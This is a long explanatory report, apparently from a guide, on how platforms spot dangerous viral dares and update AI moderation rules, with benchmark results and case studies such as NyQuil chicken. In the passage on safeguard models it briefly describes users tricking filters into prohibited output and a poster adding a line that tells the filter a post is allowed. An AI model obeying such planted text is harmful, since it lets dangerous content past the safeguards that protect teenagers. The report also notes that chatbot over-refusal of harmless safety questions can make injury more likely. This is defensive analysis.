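The 5% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 1%, only about 8% of alarms would be correct. According to Evans, when TikTok asked teenagers about a recent challenge they had seen, they described 3% of the challenges as very dangerous and another 14% as risky and dangerous. These figures cover only challenges, though, and many sudden rises in posts have nothing to do with a challenge.

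A second check can improve these odds considerably. If a reviewer confirms 40 of the 45 real dangers and dismisses 76 of the 95 false alarms, 59 cases remain and 68% of them are real. But the reviewer has also dismissed five real dangers, and the detector had already missed five others. The improvement will be smaller if the same thing misleads both the detector and the reviewer, as news coverage easily can.

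### How news coverage contaminates the signal

After a newspaper reports a dare, people search for its name, post warnings and ask chatbots about it. Searches for chicken cooked in NyQuil, a cold medicine, rose after an official warning in 2022. If searches, posts and chatbot questions all rise on the same day, they may be reactions to one article rather than independent signs of a trend.

TikTok's focus on rule-breaking posts may not prevent alerts about hoaxes that nobody is taking part in. In 2021 the company announced that it would start removing alarmist warnings about self-harm hoaxes. If its system counts those warnings as violations, they could trigger an alert.

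The company can check whether the rise began before the first article. If it did, coverage cannot have started it, although a warning shared privately between parents still could have. The company can also count posts from people who say they have tried the dare separately. Suppose that only five of the 95 posts on day five in the earlier example were of this kind, and that there had been four or five such posts every day that week. The alarm would have correctly detected a rise in attention, but there would be no sign that more people were taking part.

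American poison centres already make a similar distinction. An exposure call concerns a person or animal that may have been poisoned, while an information call is a question with no known exposure, according to the *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System*. Mowry and colleagues reported that the national database recorded about 2.19 million human exposures and 806,000 information calls in 2013. If only information calls rise after a news story, more people are asking about the dare, but there is no evidence yet that more are getting hurt.

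If a company recalculates the normal count m from weeks of heavy coverage, it may set m so high that a real increase in attempts later triggers no alarm.

### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer can start by separating first-hand posts from second-hand ones. Videos of people doing a dare, or accounts from friends who were there, suggest the trend is real. If nearly every post is a warning, the trend may be a hoax. But a platform may already have removed the first-hand videos, and victims of blackmail groups such as 764 have strong reasons not to post.

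The reviewer can next compare mentions of the trend with injuries by asking a poison centre or hospital whether it has treated anyone, how old the patients were and whether they acted deliberately. Age matters because the product used in a trend may also cause much more common accidents, as happened with laundry pods. In the first few days, a lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety, because patients may not yet have sought help or mentioned the dare.

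The reviewer also needs to find the earliest source, by sorting posts by date and following each article back to whatever it cites. That source may be a video of the act, a police report about a named incident or a Facebook post by someone who had heard about it from a friend. Upload dates can mislead, because people repost old videos as new. Searching for a description of the act as well as its current name can uncover an earlier version, perhaps with injury records.

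Checking how many people are behind the rise also helps. A hundred posts with nearly the same wording could come from an advertiser, a group of pranksters or one person with automated accounts. Tamkin and colleagues found many Claude accounts using an identical, complex prompt, and concluded that the accounts were coordinated.

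## How can the rules be changed without retraining the model?

Once a reviewer has decided that a trend is real and dangerous, someone has to put a rule about it into the system. That can take an afternoon or several months, depending mainly on where the system keeps its rules. Companies use or are testing four designs:

| Method | What people edit | When a change takes effect | How it tends to fail |
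|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples, followed by retraining | After weeks or months | It applies the old rule until the retraining is complete |
| Policy prompt | The written rule | As soon as the company installs the new text | The model misreads the rule or applies it too broadly |
| Case library | Stored examples and their labels | As soon as moderators have labelled the cases | It finds the wrong past cases, or too few |
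| Separate summary and policy models | The written rule and the training data of a text-only model | After a lighter round of training | The summary leaves out a detail that the rule needs |

### Rules in a model's weights

A traditional classifier learns from examples that people have labelled according to the safety policy, and never reads the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can change how it treats dangerous challenges by rewriting a sentence.

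The classifier keeps applying the old policy until the company retrains it. Human moderators may already be following the new policy, so they and the classifier can reach different decisions about the same video.

Trained classifiers are still useful because they are fast and cheap to run. OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. Training can therefore be worth the wait for a harm that has existed for years, but a dare that appeared last week is too new to have that many examples.

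### Rules as text

A policy prompt is a safety policy that a model reads when it judges an item. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 this way in 2023. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models built for this task, which anyone can download and run. Each model receives a policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. If someone rewrites the policy, the model applies the new version to the next item.

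The policy text can supply knowledge that the model lacks. For example, one sentence in the policy can explain the "Beat the Sign" dare to a model trained before the dare appeared.

The method still depends on earlier training. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. This taught the model to apply written rules, including ones it has never seen.

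OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two released models with Safety Reasoner, with the ordinary gpt-oss models they came from, and with GPT-5 Thinking, then one of the company's main models. In the first test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if its answer was correct under every policy. The other two tests used public datasets, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and another containing questions to a chatbot.

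| Model | Right under every policy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, chatbot questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score understates the model's accuracy on individual policies. If there had been five policies and the errors had been independent, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each one. The extra training helped most on this test, where the larger model gained 14 points over ordinary gpt-oss, compared with 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public datasets. None of the tests involved changing a policy and checking whether the model followed the change.

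The main practical limit is that reasoning about every post takes too much time and computing power. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier and sends only the content it flags to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

This arrangement brings back the old problem when a new dare appears, because the small classifier is an ordinary trained one and may not recognise posts about the dare as relevant. Suppose it forwards 60% of those posts to the reasoning model, which uses its new rule to catch 90% of the posts it receives. The system then catches 54% overall, and rewording the rule cannot raise that above 60%.

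The released models are also limited to text, but most dares are videos, so another program has to describe or transcribe each video first. The models' written reasoning can help a developer find out why a rule went wrong, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning may contain invented content that does not reflect the policy.

The safeguard models are also easier to manipulate than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI tested whether a user could trick each model into producing a phrase that its instructions prohibited. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the original models. OpenAI ran these tests in chat, but someone posting a dare could similarly add a line telling the filter that the post is allowed.

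### A ready-made rule on dangerous challenges

In March 2026 OpenAI published six policies on risks to teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. One covers "dangerous activities and challenges". Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media, contributed to the policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general safety goal into precise rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent decisions or filters that block too much. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and tells developers to adapt them.

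Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, offers a test for the same category. According to *Teen Safety Plugins*, the test checks whether a system "encourages dangerous challenges, risky stunts, unsafe experimentation, or unsafe at-home procedures". The software writes requests a teenager might make and grades the answers. A good answer warns about the risk, such as choking or poisoning, and may point to a trusted adult or a poison centre. An answer fails if it gives steps, measurements or a list of tools for a risky procedure. The wording is Promptfoo's, not OpenAI's. The test applies to a chatbot's answers, while OpenAI's policies can label any text.

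A definition like this one names no specific dare, so it could cover dares that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. It works only if the model can detect the danger from the post. If a dare has an innocent name, the company would have to add a note about that dare.

*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of technical notes on the models, recommends that a policy prompt have four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and a few borderline examples. A sample policy on *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page from the AI model hosting company Groq, also opens with instructions and definitions.

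### A test on Bluesky posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested policy prompts on posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts in four groups of 1,000:

- random posts;
- posts that Bluesky's own system had labelled as harmful, spread across nine labels such as threats and self-harm;
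- unlabelled posts that most resembled the labelled ones;
- posts from verified organisations, which should be harmless.

Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. They considered 2.7% of the random posts harmful. In the third group the share was 35%, although Bluesky had labelled none of those posts.

The models then judged the same posts with the full policy in their prompt. These are the results for the random posts:

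| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini, the best model, had an F1 nearly three times that of the system Bluesky uses. But harmful posts are so rare that the comparison depends on very few of them; the published scores are consistent with a total of 24. If so, Gemini caught 16 and wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts, while Bluesky's system caught three and wrongly flagged none. The gap in recall is too large to be due to chance, but nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless.

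Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over roughly ten months. At that volume, 13 mistakes in about 1,000 posts would mean nearly 50,000 wrongly flagged posts a day. Gemini's precision was much better where harmful posts were common, at 0.88 in the group that Bluesky had already labelled. None of the four models flagged a post from the verified organisations.

When given only the names and short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human judges did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The full policy slowed Gemma somewhat, from 61 posts a minute to 49.

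A model may not use all of a long policy. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma and Qwen to cite the rules behind their decisions on the labelled posts, 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post. Still, Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's more than 26,000, so a new sentence about a dare could easily have little effect in policies this long.

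The team also tried replacing the detailed rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. With ten typical posts for each label, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with written rules. If there were 24 harmful posts, the difference is one extra false alarm. But the examples included images, which made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and multiplied the cost of using Gemini by 2.7 and GPT-5.6 by 32.

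Choosing the past violations most similar to the new post worked much worse, because the models then flagged too many posts. One likely reason is that nearly all the examples were violations, so a harmless post that superficially resembled them appeared among harmful ones.

Models built for safety did badly. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own categories. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it scored 0.24, while the general model Meta adapted it from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a safety model that is supposed to accept any policy, flagged a third of the random posts and scored below its base model. Safety training evidently does not always make a model better at following new rules, although it did in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard.

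ModerationBench measures how well models follow one fixed policy. Majumdar and colleagues left open what happens when a policy changes. None of Bluesky's nine labels is about dangerous challenges.

### When an edited rule changes too little or too much

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a good test of what editing a rule does, because the same word can be an insult in one post and friendly in the next. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave several models 300 posts containing such words, which people from the communities concerned had already judged. They first asked the models to judge each post with only a basic description of the task, then added definitions of reclaimed and insulting use.

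The definitions helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse, because most of the decisions those two changed had been right. All four are older models, and current ones may respond better.

The definitions had a stronger effect on the explanations. Models began to use words from the definitions, even when explaining the opposite decision. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the new instructions, became one of the most typical words in explanations of why a post was insulting. A company therefore cannot assume that a new rule is working just because the model's explanation quotes it.

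ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, gives the probability that a post breaks a written rule. Chance and Chang added a sentence exempting reclaimed language to its hate speech rule. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for insulting ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 because the model had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, but the added sentence also made it more likely to miss real insults.

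The same could happen with a rule on dares. A company that finds its filter blocking warnings from parents and teachers might add "warnings are allowed" to the rule. If the model then lowers its scores for every post that mentions the dare, some invitations to take part will also get through.

### Deciding by past cases

A case library helps with distinctions that are easier to show than to define. It contains past items with their labels, and the system judges a new item by comparing it with them. Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues described in 2024, was an early version for AI moderation. It retrieves similar safe and unsafe examples and gives them to a fine-tuned language model, which makes the decision. Adding an example to the library can correct a mistake immediately, but the model may misread the examples or give them too little weight.

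Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, has developed a system that removes this last judgement by a model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe how it handles a post:

1. **Extraction.** A model called NoteCap reads the post, including any images, video frames and transcribed speech. It copies out six to eight suspicious phrases word for word, summarises the main claim, and records the topic, subtopic and type of expression.
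2. **Comparison.** A second model turns this record into an embedding, and the system finds the 16 library cases with the most similar embeddings.
3. **Thresholds.** Each case has its own minimum similarity. If the new post is less similar to the case than that, the case gets no vote. Cases in which the risk is subtle have higher thresholds, so that they count only for very close matches.
4. **Voting.** Each remaining case casts one vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. Average similarity breaks a tie. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer.

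Case *i* votes only if sᵢ ≥ τᵢ, where sᵢ is its similarity to the new post and τᵢ is its threshold. A case that barely qualifies counts as much as one almost identical to the post.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library by keyword or with sample posts to find affected cases, then relabel them without changing the models.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then changed the policy by adding four exemptions, for example for legal advice and for factual statements about one person. This lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts whose content had not changed. The table gives average precision and recall across the four levels:

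| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Policy prompt without examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model lost between 11 and 14. However, CaseLaw had a large advantage. Its library came from the 40,000 training posts, and moderators had corrected about 8,000 of its cases if the relabelled posts were evenly distributed. Lu and colleagues do not say whether Class-RAG or the fine-tuned model also received the new labels.

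The size of the losses suggests that they did not. A system that was right on about 79% of posts and kept giving the same answers after a fifth of the labels changed would still be right on about 63%, plus a few it had previously gotten wrong. Class-RAG's recall of 66% is close to that. The experiment shows that a case library can handle a large revision without retraining, but it is weaker evidence that voting works better than other methods given the same new labels.

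The policy prompt's low scores also need cautious interpretation, because they come from one medium-sized model on a task with four levels and fine distinctions, whereas the models in ModerationBench mainly chose between harmful and harmless. A company should compare the two methods on its own content before choosing one.

### New rules on familiar content

The RedNote test changed the rules and kept the posts the same. Lu and colleagues designed CaseLaw expecting policies to change while the meaning of content stays fairly stable. With a new dare, the reverse is often true, because the act or its name is new while the rule against encouraging serious injury may be years old.

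NoteCap could then fail at the first step. It learned which phrases look suspicious from 100,000 human-annotated posts, and it does not change afterwards. If a toy's name never appeared in a dangerous context during training, NoteCap may leave the name out of its record. The system then compares an incomplete description with the library, so adding the right case to the library may not help.

A new dare also starts with few cases in the library. In the RedNote tests, F1 averaged across the four levels was 64% with a library of 1,000 cases and 84% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the average fell to 69%, and the system caught only 51% of posts in its worst category. Adding many copies of one viral video is a poor remedy, because F1 fell to about 70% when three-quarters of the cases were near-duplicates.

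CaseLaw has two features that would be useful in the first days of a trend. First, it sends a post unlike anything in the library to a person instead of guessing, though someone has to be available to look at it. Second, it is very consistent. Over five runs on 5,000 posts, NoteCap's descriptions always led to the same five closest cases, while descriptions from GPT-6.1 Sol led to a different set for about one post in ten. Consistency makes errors easier to trace, but the system also repeats each error until someone corrects the library.

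### A summary between two models

Researchers at Meta have tried a third approach, which still involves some training but much less than rebuilding a whole classifier. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which one model summarizes images, video and text, and a second uses only the summary and the policy to decide whether the item breaks the rule. When the policy changes, the company can retrain the second model on text alone.

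The two models also train each other. The first writes several summaries of the same item and is rewarded for those that lead the second to the right decision. The second then trains on the improved summaries.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on advertisements that promised one thing and linked to another. A model with only a policy prompt caught misleading advertisements well but wrongly flagged 48% of the legitimate ones. The full two-model system reduced that to 19%. Splitting the task without any training brought almost no improvement, so the benefit came from the training.

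The most relevant result for new dares is that training worked almost as well without any real misleading advertisements. Another model looked at legitimate advertisements and wrote summaries of misleading variants for the second model to learn from. F1 on misleading advertisements was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the version trained on real ones. If this worked for dares, a company could prepare a filter before there were videos of children getting hurt.

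That is far from certain, because the study covers only misleading advertisements. The model that invented the variants worked from a catalogue of typical deceptions, and for a new dare someone would first have to describe the act correctly. The first model also learns to include in its summaries whatever helps with the current policy, so it may leave out a detail that a later rule depends on. It would then need retraining too.

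### One invented dare in two systems

Suppose that teenagers start posting a "Statue Challenge", in which they stand in front of moving cars and refuse to step aside. A company with a policy prompt might quickly add this rule:

> Flag posts that show or encourage the Statue Challenge, in which people stand still in the street and dare others to try it.

The next day the filter blocks a street performer. He has painted himself silver, stood motionless in a market square for three hours and invited passers-by to do the same. The model has followed the rule correctly, because the rule never mentions cars. The company rewrites it in four parts:

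> **Instruction:** Label the post "violation" or "allowed".
>
> **Definition:** In the Statue Challenge, people stand in the path of moving vehicles and refuse to move.
>
> **Criteria:** A post is a violation if it encourages the challenge or shows it approvingly. Warnings, news reports and questions are allowed, as are posts about standing still away from traffic.
>
> **Examples:** "Made the bus stop, your turn" is a violation. "Three hours as a silver statue in the square, come and try" is allowed.

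The new definition fixes the mistake for performers and for children playing musical statues, whom nobody had thought of. But under this definition, the model may still treat an approving video as a warning if the person posting it adds the caption "Warning, don't try this".

A company with a case library would add examples instead. Moderators start with two posts by people doing the dare (A and B) and a school's warning (C). The street performer's post resembles A and B closely enough for both to vote against it, so the system flags it. The moderators add that post to the library as case D, labeled "harmless". Then a second performer posts something similar, and another teenager posts the real dare. Every threshold is 0.80, and no other case in the library is similar enough to vote.

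| Case | Label | Similarity to second performer | Similarity to new dare post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dare video | Harmful | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| B: dare video | Harmful | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| C: school warning | Harmless | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| D: first performer | Harmless | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The system correctly flags the new dare post by two votes to none. But it also flags the second performer by two votes to one, even though case D is by far the closest match. This happens because the system uses similarity only to break ties.

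The moderators could raise the thresholds of A and B to 0.85. The performer's post would then pass, but the dare post would get no votes and would wait for a human reviewer. A better correction is to add two more harmless cases, such as a living-statue festival and a playground game. If both are similar enough to the performer's post and not to the dare, the performer's post passes by three votes to two and the dare post still fails. Adding two more dare videos to the library could reverse the performer's result again, so moderators have to keep adding harmless cases along with the harmful ones.

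In this example, the written rule was easier to correct because one phrase about moving vehicles distinguished the dare from everything that resembled it. A library would work better if moderators could recognise the dare on sight but could not agree on a definition.

### Testing a rule before release

The street performer case would have been easy to find in advance. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes a set of labelled examples for each policy, with instructions for developers to run the matching set before they release a change. A set for the Statue Challenge would need posts that name the dare, posts that show it without naming it, warnings and questions about it, and similar-looking harmless posts. It should also include older material unrelated to the dare, since a new paragraph can affect how a model applies the rest of the policy.

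A rule that makes no mistakes on a small test set may still make many in use. If it wrongly flags none of *n* harmless posts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 60 posts without a mistake, the rate could still be 5%, which would mean 500 wrong decisions a day if 10,000 similar posts appear daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 posts with no mistakes.

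In the first days, a company may have to write many of the examples itself. Someone who writes both the rule and the examples is likely to overlook the same things in both, so a second person should write some of the examples. If the company rewrites the rule to fix failures, it needs new examples for the next test, because the new wording was written to fit the old ones. The company should also run each example through the model several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Lu and colleagues point out.

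Prepared test sets usually have a much higher share of harmful posts than ordinary traffic does, which makes precision look better, as it did for Gemini in ModerationBench. To get a realistic figure, a company can run the new rule on the previous day's posts without acting on the results, and have reviewers read a sample of the posts it flags. The reviewers should also read some posts that mention the dare but weren't flagged.

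## When does reacting do more harm than waiting?

A company can write a good rule about a dare, test it properly, and still do harm by drawing too much attention to the dare. In September 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the public not to cook chicken in the cold medicine NyQuil. The medical advice was sound, but there is little sign that anyone needed it.

### The NyQuil chicken warning

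The idea of cooking chicken in NyQuil began as a joke by Tristan Depew, who tweeted a picture of it in 2017 and has said he never meant anyone to eat it, according to MPR News' *Please don't cook chicken in NyQuil, the FDA asks TikTok users*. The joke resurfaced over the years on message boards for pranks and disgusting food. In a 2020 video, a TikTok user tells viewers to pour "four-thirds" of a bottle over the chicken and turns it with a hair straightener. Snopes' *The ‘NyQuil Chicken Challenge’ Prompted an FDA Warning* found no evidence that more than a few people had taken part. Most of the other videos seem to have been reactions to a handful like this one.

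The FDA's statement, dated 15 September, covered dares involving medicines in general and included advice on storing them safely, but many headlines were about NyQuil chicken. TikTok told Fox News that people had searched for it fewer than five times on 14 September and about 7,000 times on 21 September. Business Insider's *TikTok's interest in 'NyQuil chicken' increased 1,400% following the FDA's warning* (2022) gives this roughly 1,400-fold increase as 1,400%, which would have meant only about 75 searches.

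The warning and the coverage of it probably caused most of the rise, but the timing leaves some doubt. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found that a tweet containing the old video went viral on 15 September and that the statement appeared online only on 20 September. The technology site Gizmodo reported that Google searches began to climb on 18 September. If both are right, people were already looking for NyQuil chicken before the FDA published its warning. Google searches had also reached a higher peak in January 2022, months earlier. To isolate the warning's effect, a researcher would need a comparison, such as a similar dare that resurfaced that week without an official statement, and TikTok's figures don't include one.

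The searches also don't show that anyone cooked the chicken, since many people were presumably looking up a strange news story. Outsiders could not count how many people had made a video, because TikTok users mostly find videos through their feed and the company had removed some of the videos. The figures came from TikTok and supported its statement that the dare was "not trending" on its app. Ryan Marino, a medical toxicologist, told Gizmodo that he had heard of no patient who needed care after eating it. The warning is therefore known to have generated publicity and wasted attention, but not to have led to any injuries.

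Researchers disagreed about whether the FDA should have spoken at all. Leticia Bode, who studies how to correct misinformation, pointed to *The Debunking Handbook*, a 2020 guide that recommends monitoring a falsehood few people know and debunking one that has spread. She thought NyQuil chicken could fit either description. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health misinformation, preferred to err on the side of correcting quickly and cited research showing that repeating a false claim while debunking it is safe.

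Caulfield's argument is stronger for hoaxes than for dares. Debunking studies mostly measure whether people still believe the false claim afterwards, but a dare can spread without any false belief. A teenager may believe the FDA's warning about NyQuil and still have learned of the dare from it.

### What teenagers reported

In a survey on online challenges and hoaxes that TikTok commissioned in 2021, the brand consultancy The Value Engineers questioned 5,400 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 4,500 parents and 1,000 educators, according to CTV News' *Teens participate in online challenges, hoaxes for views and to impress peers*. Of the teenagers, 21% said they had taken part in an online challenge, 2% in one they considered risky or dangerous, and 0.3% in one they considered very dangerous.

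The last figure, 0.3%, represents about 16 people, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.5%. It also depends on the teenagers' own judgement, so someone who had played the choking game and thought it was safe would not have counted. Even if 0.3% is accurate, that is 3,000 teenagers in every million.

Hoaxes seem to have affected more teenagers, though usually less severely. Evans reported that 31% of teenagers exposed to self-harm hoaxes felt a negative effect, and that 63% of this group, or about 20% of those exposed, said it affected their mental health. CTV News gave the 63% as a share of all teenagers, which is far too high.

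These answers cannot show whether the hoax itself or an adult's warning about it had upset the child, but there is some evidence from Childline, a British helpline. According to the Department for Education's *Harmful online challenges and online hoaxes* (2021), official advice for schools in England, children often contact Childline after viral hoaxes because they have seen distressing material that parents or schools showed them or drew to their attention.

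### Which warnings should a platform remove?

In response to the survey, TikTok decided to remove alarmist warnings about self-harm hoaxes because they treat the hoaxes as real. It continued to allow posts that calm people down and give accurate information. TikTok would presumably remove a post telling parents that Momo is hunting their children, but allow one explaining that nobody had verified an injury.

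TikTok's current policy, *Online challenges*, says the company will also remove videos about dangerous challenges that show the harmful act, explain how to do it, or give "unfounded warnings" intended to frighten people. Moderators must therefore judge both whether a warning has any basis and whether the person posting it meant to frighten people.

True warnings are much harder to tell from hoaxes in the first days, before anybody has investigated the story. A mother whose son has just burned himself copying a video may have no official source to cite, and her post may sound as frightened as any rumour. If TikTok removes it, other parents lose a true warning and the company's reviewers may lose an early first-hand account. TikTok also has a commercial reason to dislike posts that make its app look dangerous. It could reduce the risk of removing true warnings by having a person investigate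 any warning that describes a specific injury before taking it down.

### What suicide reporting shows about copying

The evidence on publicity and copying is much better for suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 20 studies that compared deaths before and after media reports. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after reports that a celebrity had died by suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published, so the true increases may be smaller.

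General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in deaths (margin of error from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise). But this estimate is per article, so the effect could still be sizeable when hundreds of outlets cover the same story. The review also excluded studies of newly emerging methods that had been rare before the coverage, though these studies would have been the closest match to a new dare.

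Publicity may also save lives. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song, titled with the number of a suicide helpline, about someone who calls it and recovers. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song*, looked at the 34 days when the song got the most attention. The helpline received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%).

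The increase in calls is a more reliable result than the decrease in suicides. The estimated decrease ranged from 36 to 453 deaths, and it was no longer statistically significant when the team included two smaller bursts of publicity.

Many countries have guidelines for reporting on suicide, under which journalists should leave out the method and tell readers where to get help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of what happened after such guidelines came out. Stories became about a third more likely to omit the method. Only three of the studies measured deaths, and their combined result was compatible with anything from a 16% fall in suicides to an 11% rise.

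A teenager who wants views on TikTok is in a different position from a person in a suicidal crisis, so these percentages don't apply to dares. The advice about content probably does. A warning that gives the dose or the steps makes a dare easier to copy. One that leaves them out and instead describes the symptoms of poisoning and gives a poison centre's number can help someone who has already tried the dare.

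### The costs of each mistake

If a company does too little about a real danger, people may get hurt, and the videos it leaves online can prompt others to copy the act. It may also lose its users' trust. Parents who learn that a platform knew about a dare and did nothing have good reason to doubt its later reassurances.

Reacting too much causes more kinds of harm than reacting too little. The most obvious harm comes from publicity. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, cites a 2019 finding by the South West Grid for Learning that media attention to hoaxes made children more interested in them. A widely publicised warning can also frighten children who would otherwise never have heard of the hoax.

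Blocking content about a dare can also block advice on avoiding injury. In TikTok's survey, 46% of teenagers wanted good information about risks and about "what is too far". They said they judged a challenge by watching other people do it, reading the comments and talking to friends. If a chatbot refuses to discuss whether a dare is safe, they are left with those sources. This kind of over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one, could make an injury more likely.

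False alarms also use up attention. Marino did not think the FDA's warning was wrong, but he said the agency had "bigger chickens to cook". According to The Education People's *Online Safety Alerts*, when schools name a particular app or challenge, adults can treat it as the whole problem and overlook the child's behaviour or vulnerability.

Companies probably notice an injured child, who may be in the news the next day, more than a parent who gets a useless refusal and closes the app. Our Safer Schools, a safeguarding service, says that people often issue warnings on the principle of "better safe than sorry". But the warning itself may make children less safe.

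### How likely does a danger have to be?

Decision theory offers a simple rule for weighing the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, Cₒ the cost of acting needlessly and Cᵤ the cost of failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cₒ, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Waiting has an expected cost of p × Cᵤ. Acting is therefore better when:

p > Cₒ ÷ (Cₒ + Cᵤ)

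Suppose that failing to act on a real danger costs 50 units. The other costs in the table are invented too.

| Response | Cost if needless | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet filter change, such as sending certain posts to a reviewer | 1 | 2% |
| Visible block on posts or searches | 5 | 9% |
| Public warning | 30 | 37.5% |

With the detector in the earlier example, 32% of alarms were correct, enough to justify a quiet filter change or a visible block but not a public warning. After a reviewer had checked the alarms, 68% of the remaining cases were real, enough to justify a public warning as well. Only 0.6% of the rises that set off no alarm were real dangers, too few to justify even the quiet filter change.

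For this rule, a danger should count as "real" only if people are doing the act or are likely to start. Boiling cold medicine is dangerous, but the FDA also needed to know how likely people were to do it.

### Why the response should grow with the evidence

A company can justify a response that takes little effort while it still knows very little. It can also undo a filter change the next morning if the story turns out to be false, but it can't make the public forget a warning.

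The rule also leaves out an option the company often has, which is to wait a day and find out more before deciding whether to act. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a dare is real, which is just enough for a public warning under the rule. A reviewer could find out by tomorrow whether it is real. A warning today would do 30 units of harm if the dare is a hoax, and a day's delay would do 2 units if it is real. The expected harm is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18 for warning today and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for waiting.

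Waiting is better until the probability reaches 30 ÷ (30 + 2), or about 94%. If the dare were spreading so fast that a day's delay did 20 units of harm, the threshold would drop to 60%. Both thresholds would be lower if the reviewer sometimes made mistakes, because waiting would then be less useful.

Smaller responses can also reduce the harm left for a public warning to prevent. If a block has already prevented 40 of the 50 units of harm, the warning can prevent only the remaining 10. The threshold for issuing the warning then rises from 37.5% to 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%.

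Some warnings reach only the people who need them. TikTok showed people who searched for the NyQuil chicken dare a notice that began "Some online challenges can be dangerous, disturbing, or even fabricated". The notice gave the dare almost no extra publicity, because those people already knew about it. A chatbot's answer has the same advantage, since it goes only to the person who asked.

The Department for Education advises schools to address a real challenge directly if they are confident that children know about it and are taking part. Schools might speak only to one age group or to individual children. The department says that naming a hoax is generally unhelpful. Hwb's *Advice for schools* warns that messages about a challenge can prompt pupils and parents to search for it.

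A company could arrange its responses like this:

| Evidence so far | Response |
|---|---|
| An unexplained rise in mentions | Watch the numbers and send posts to a reviewer |
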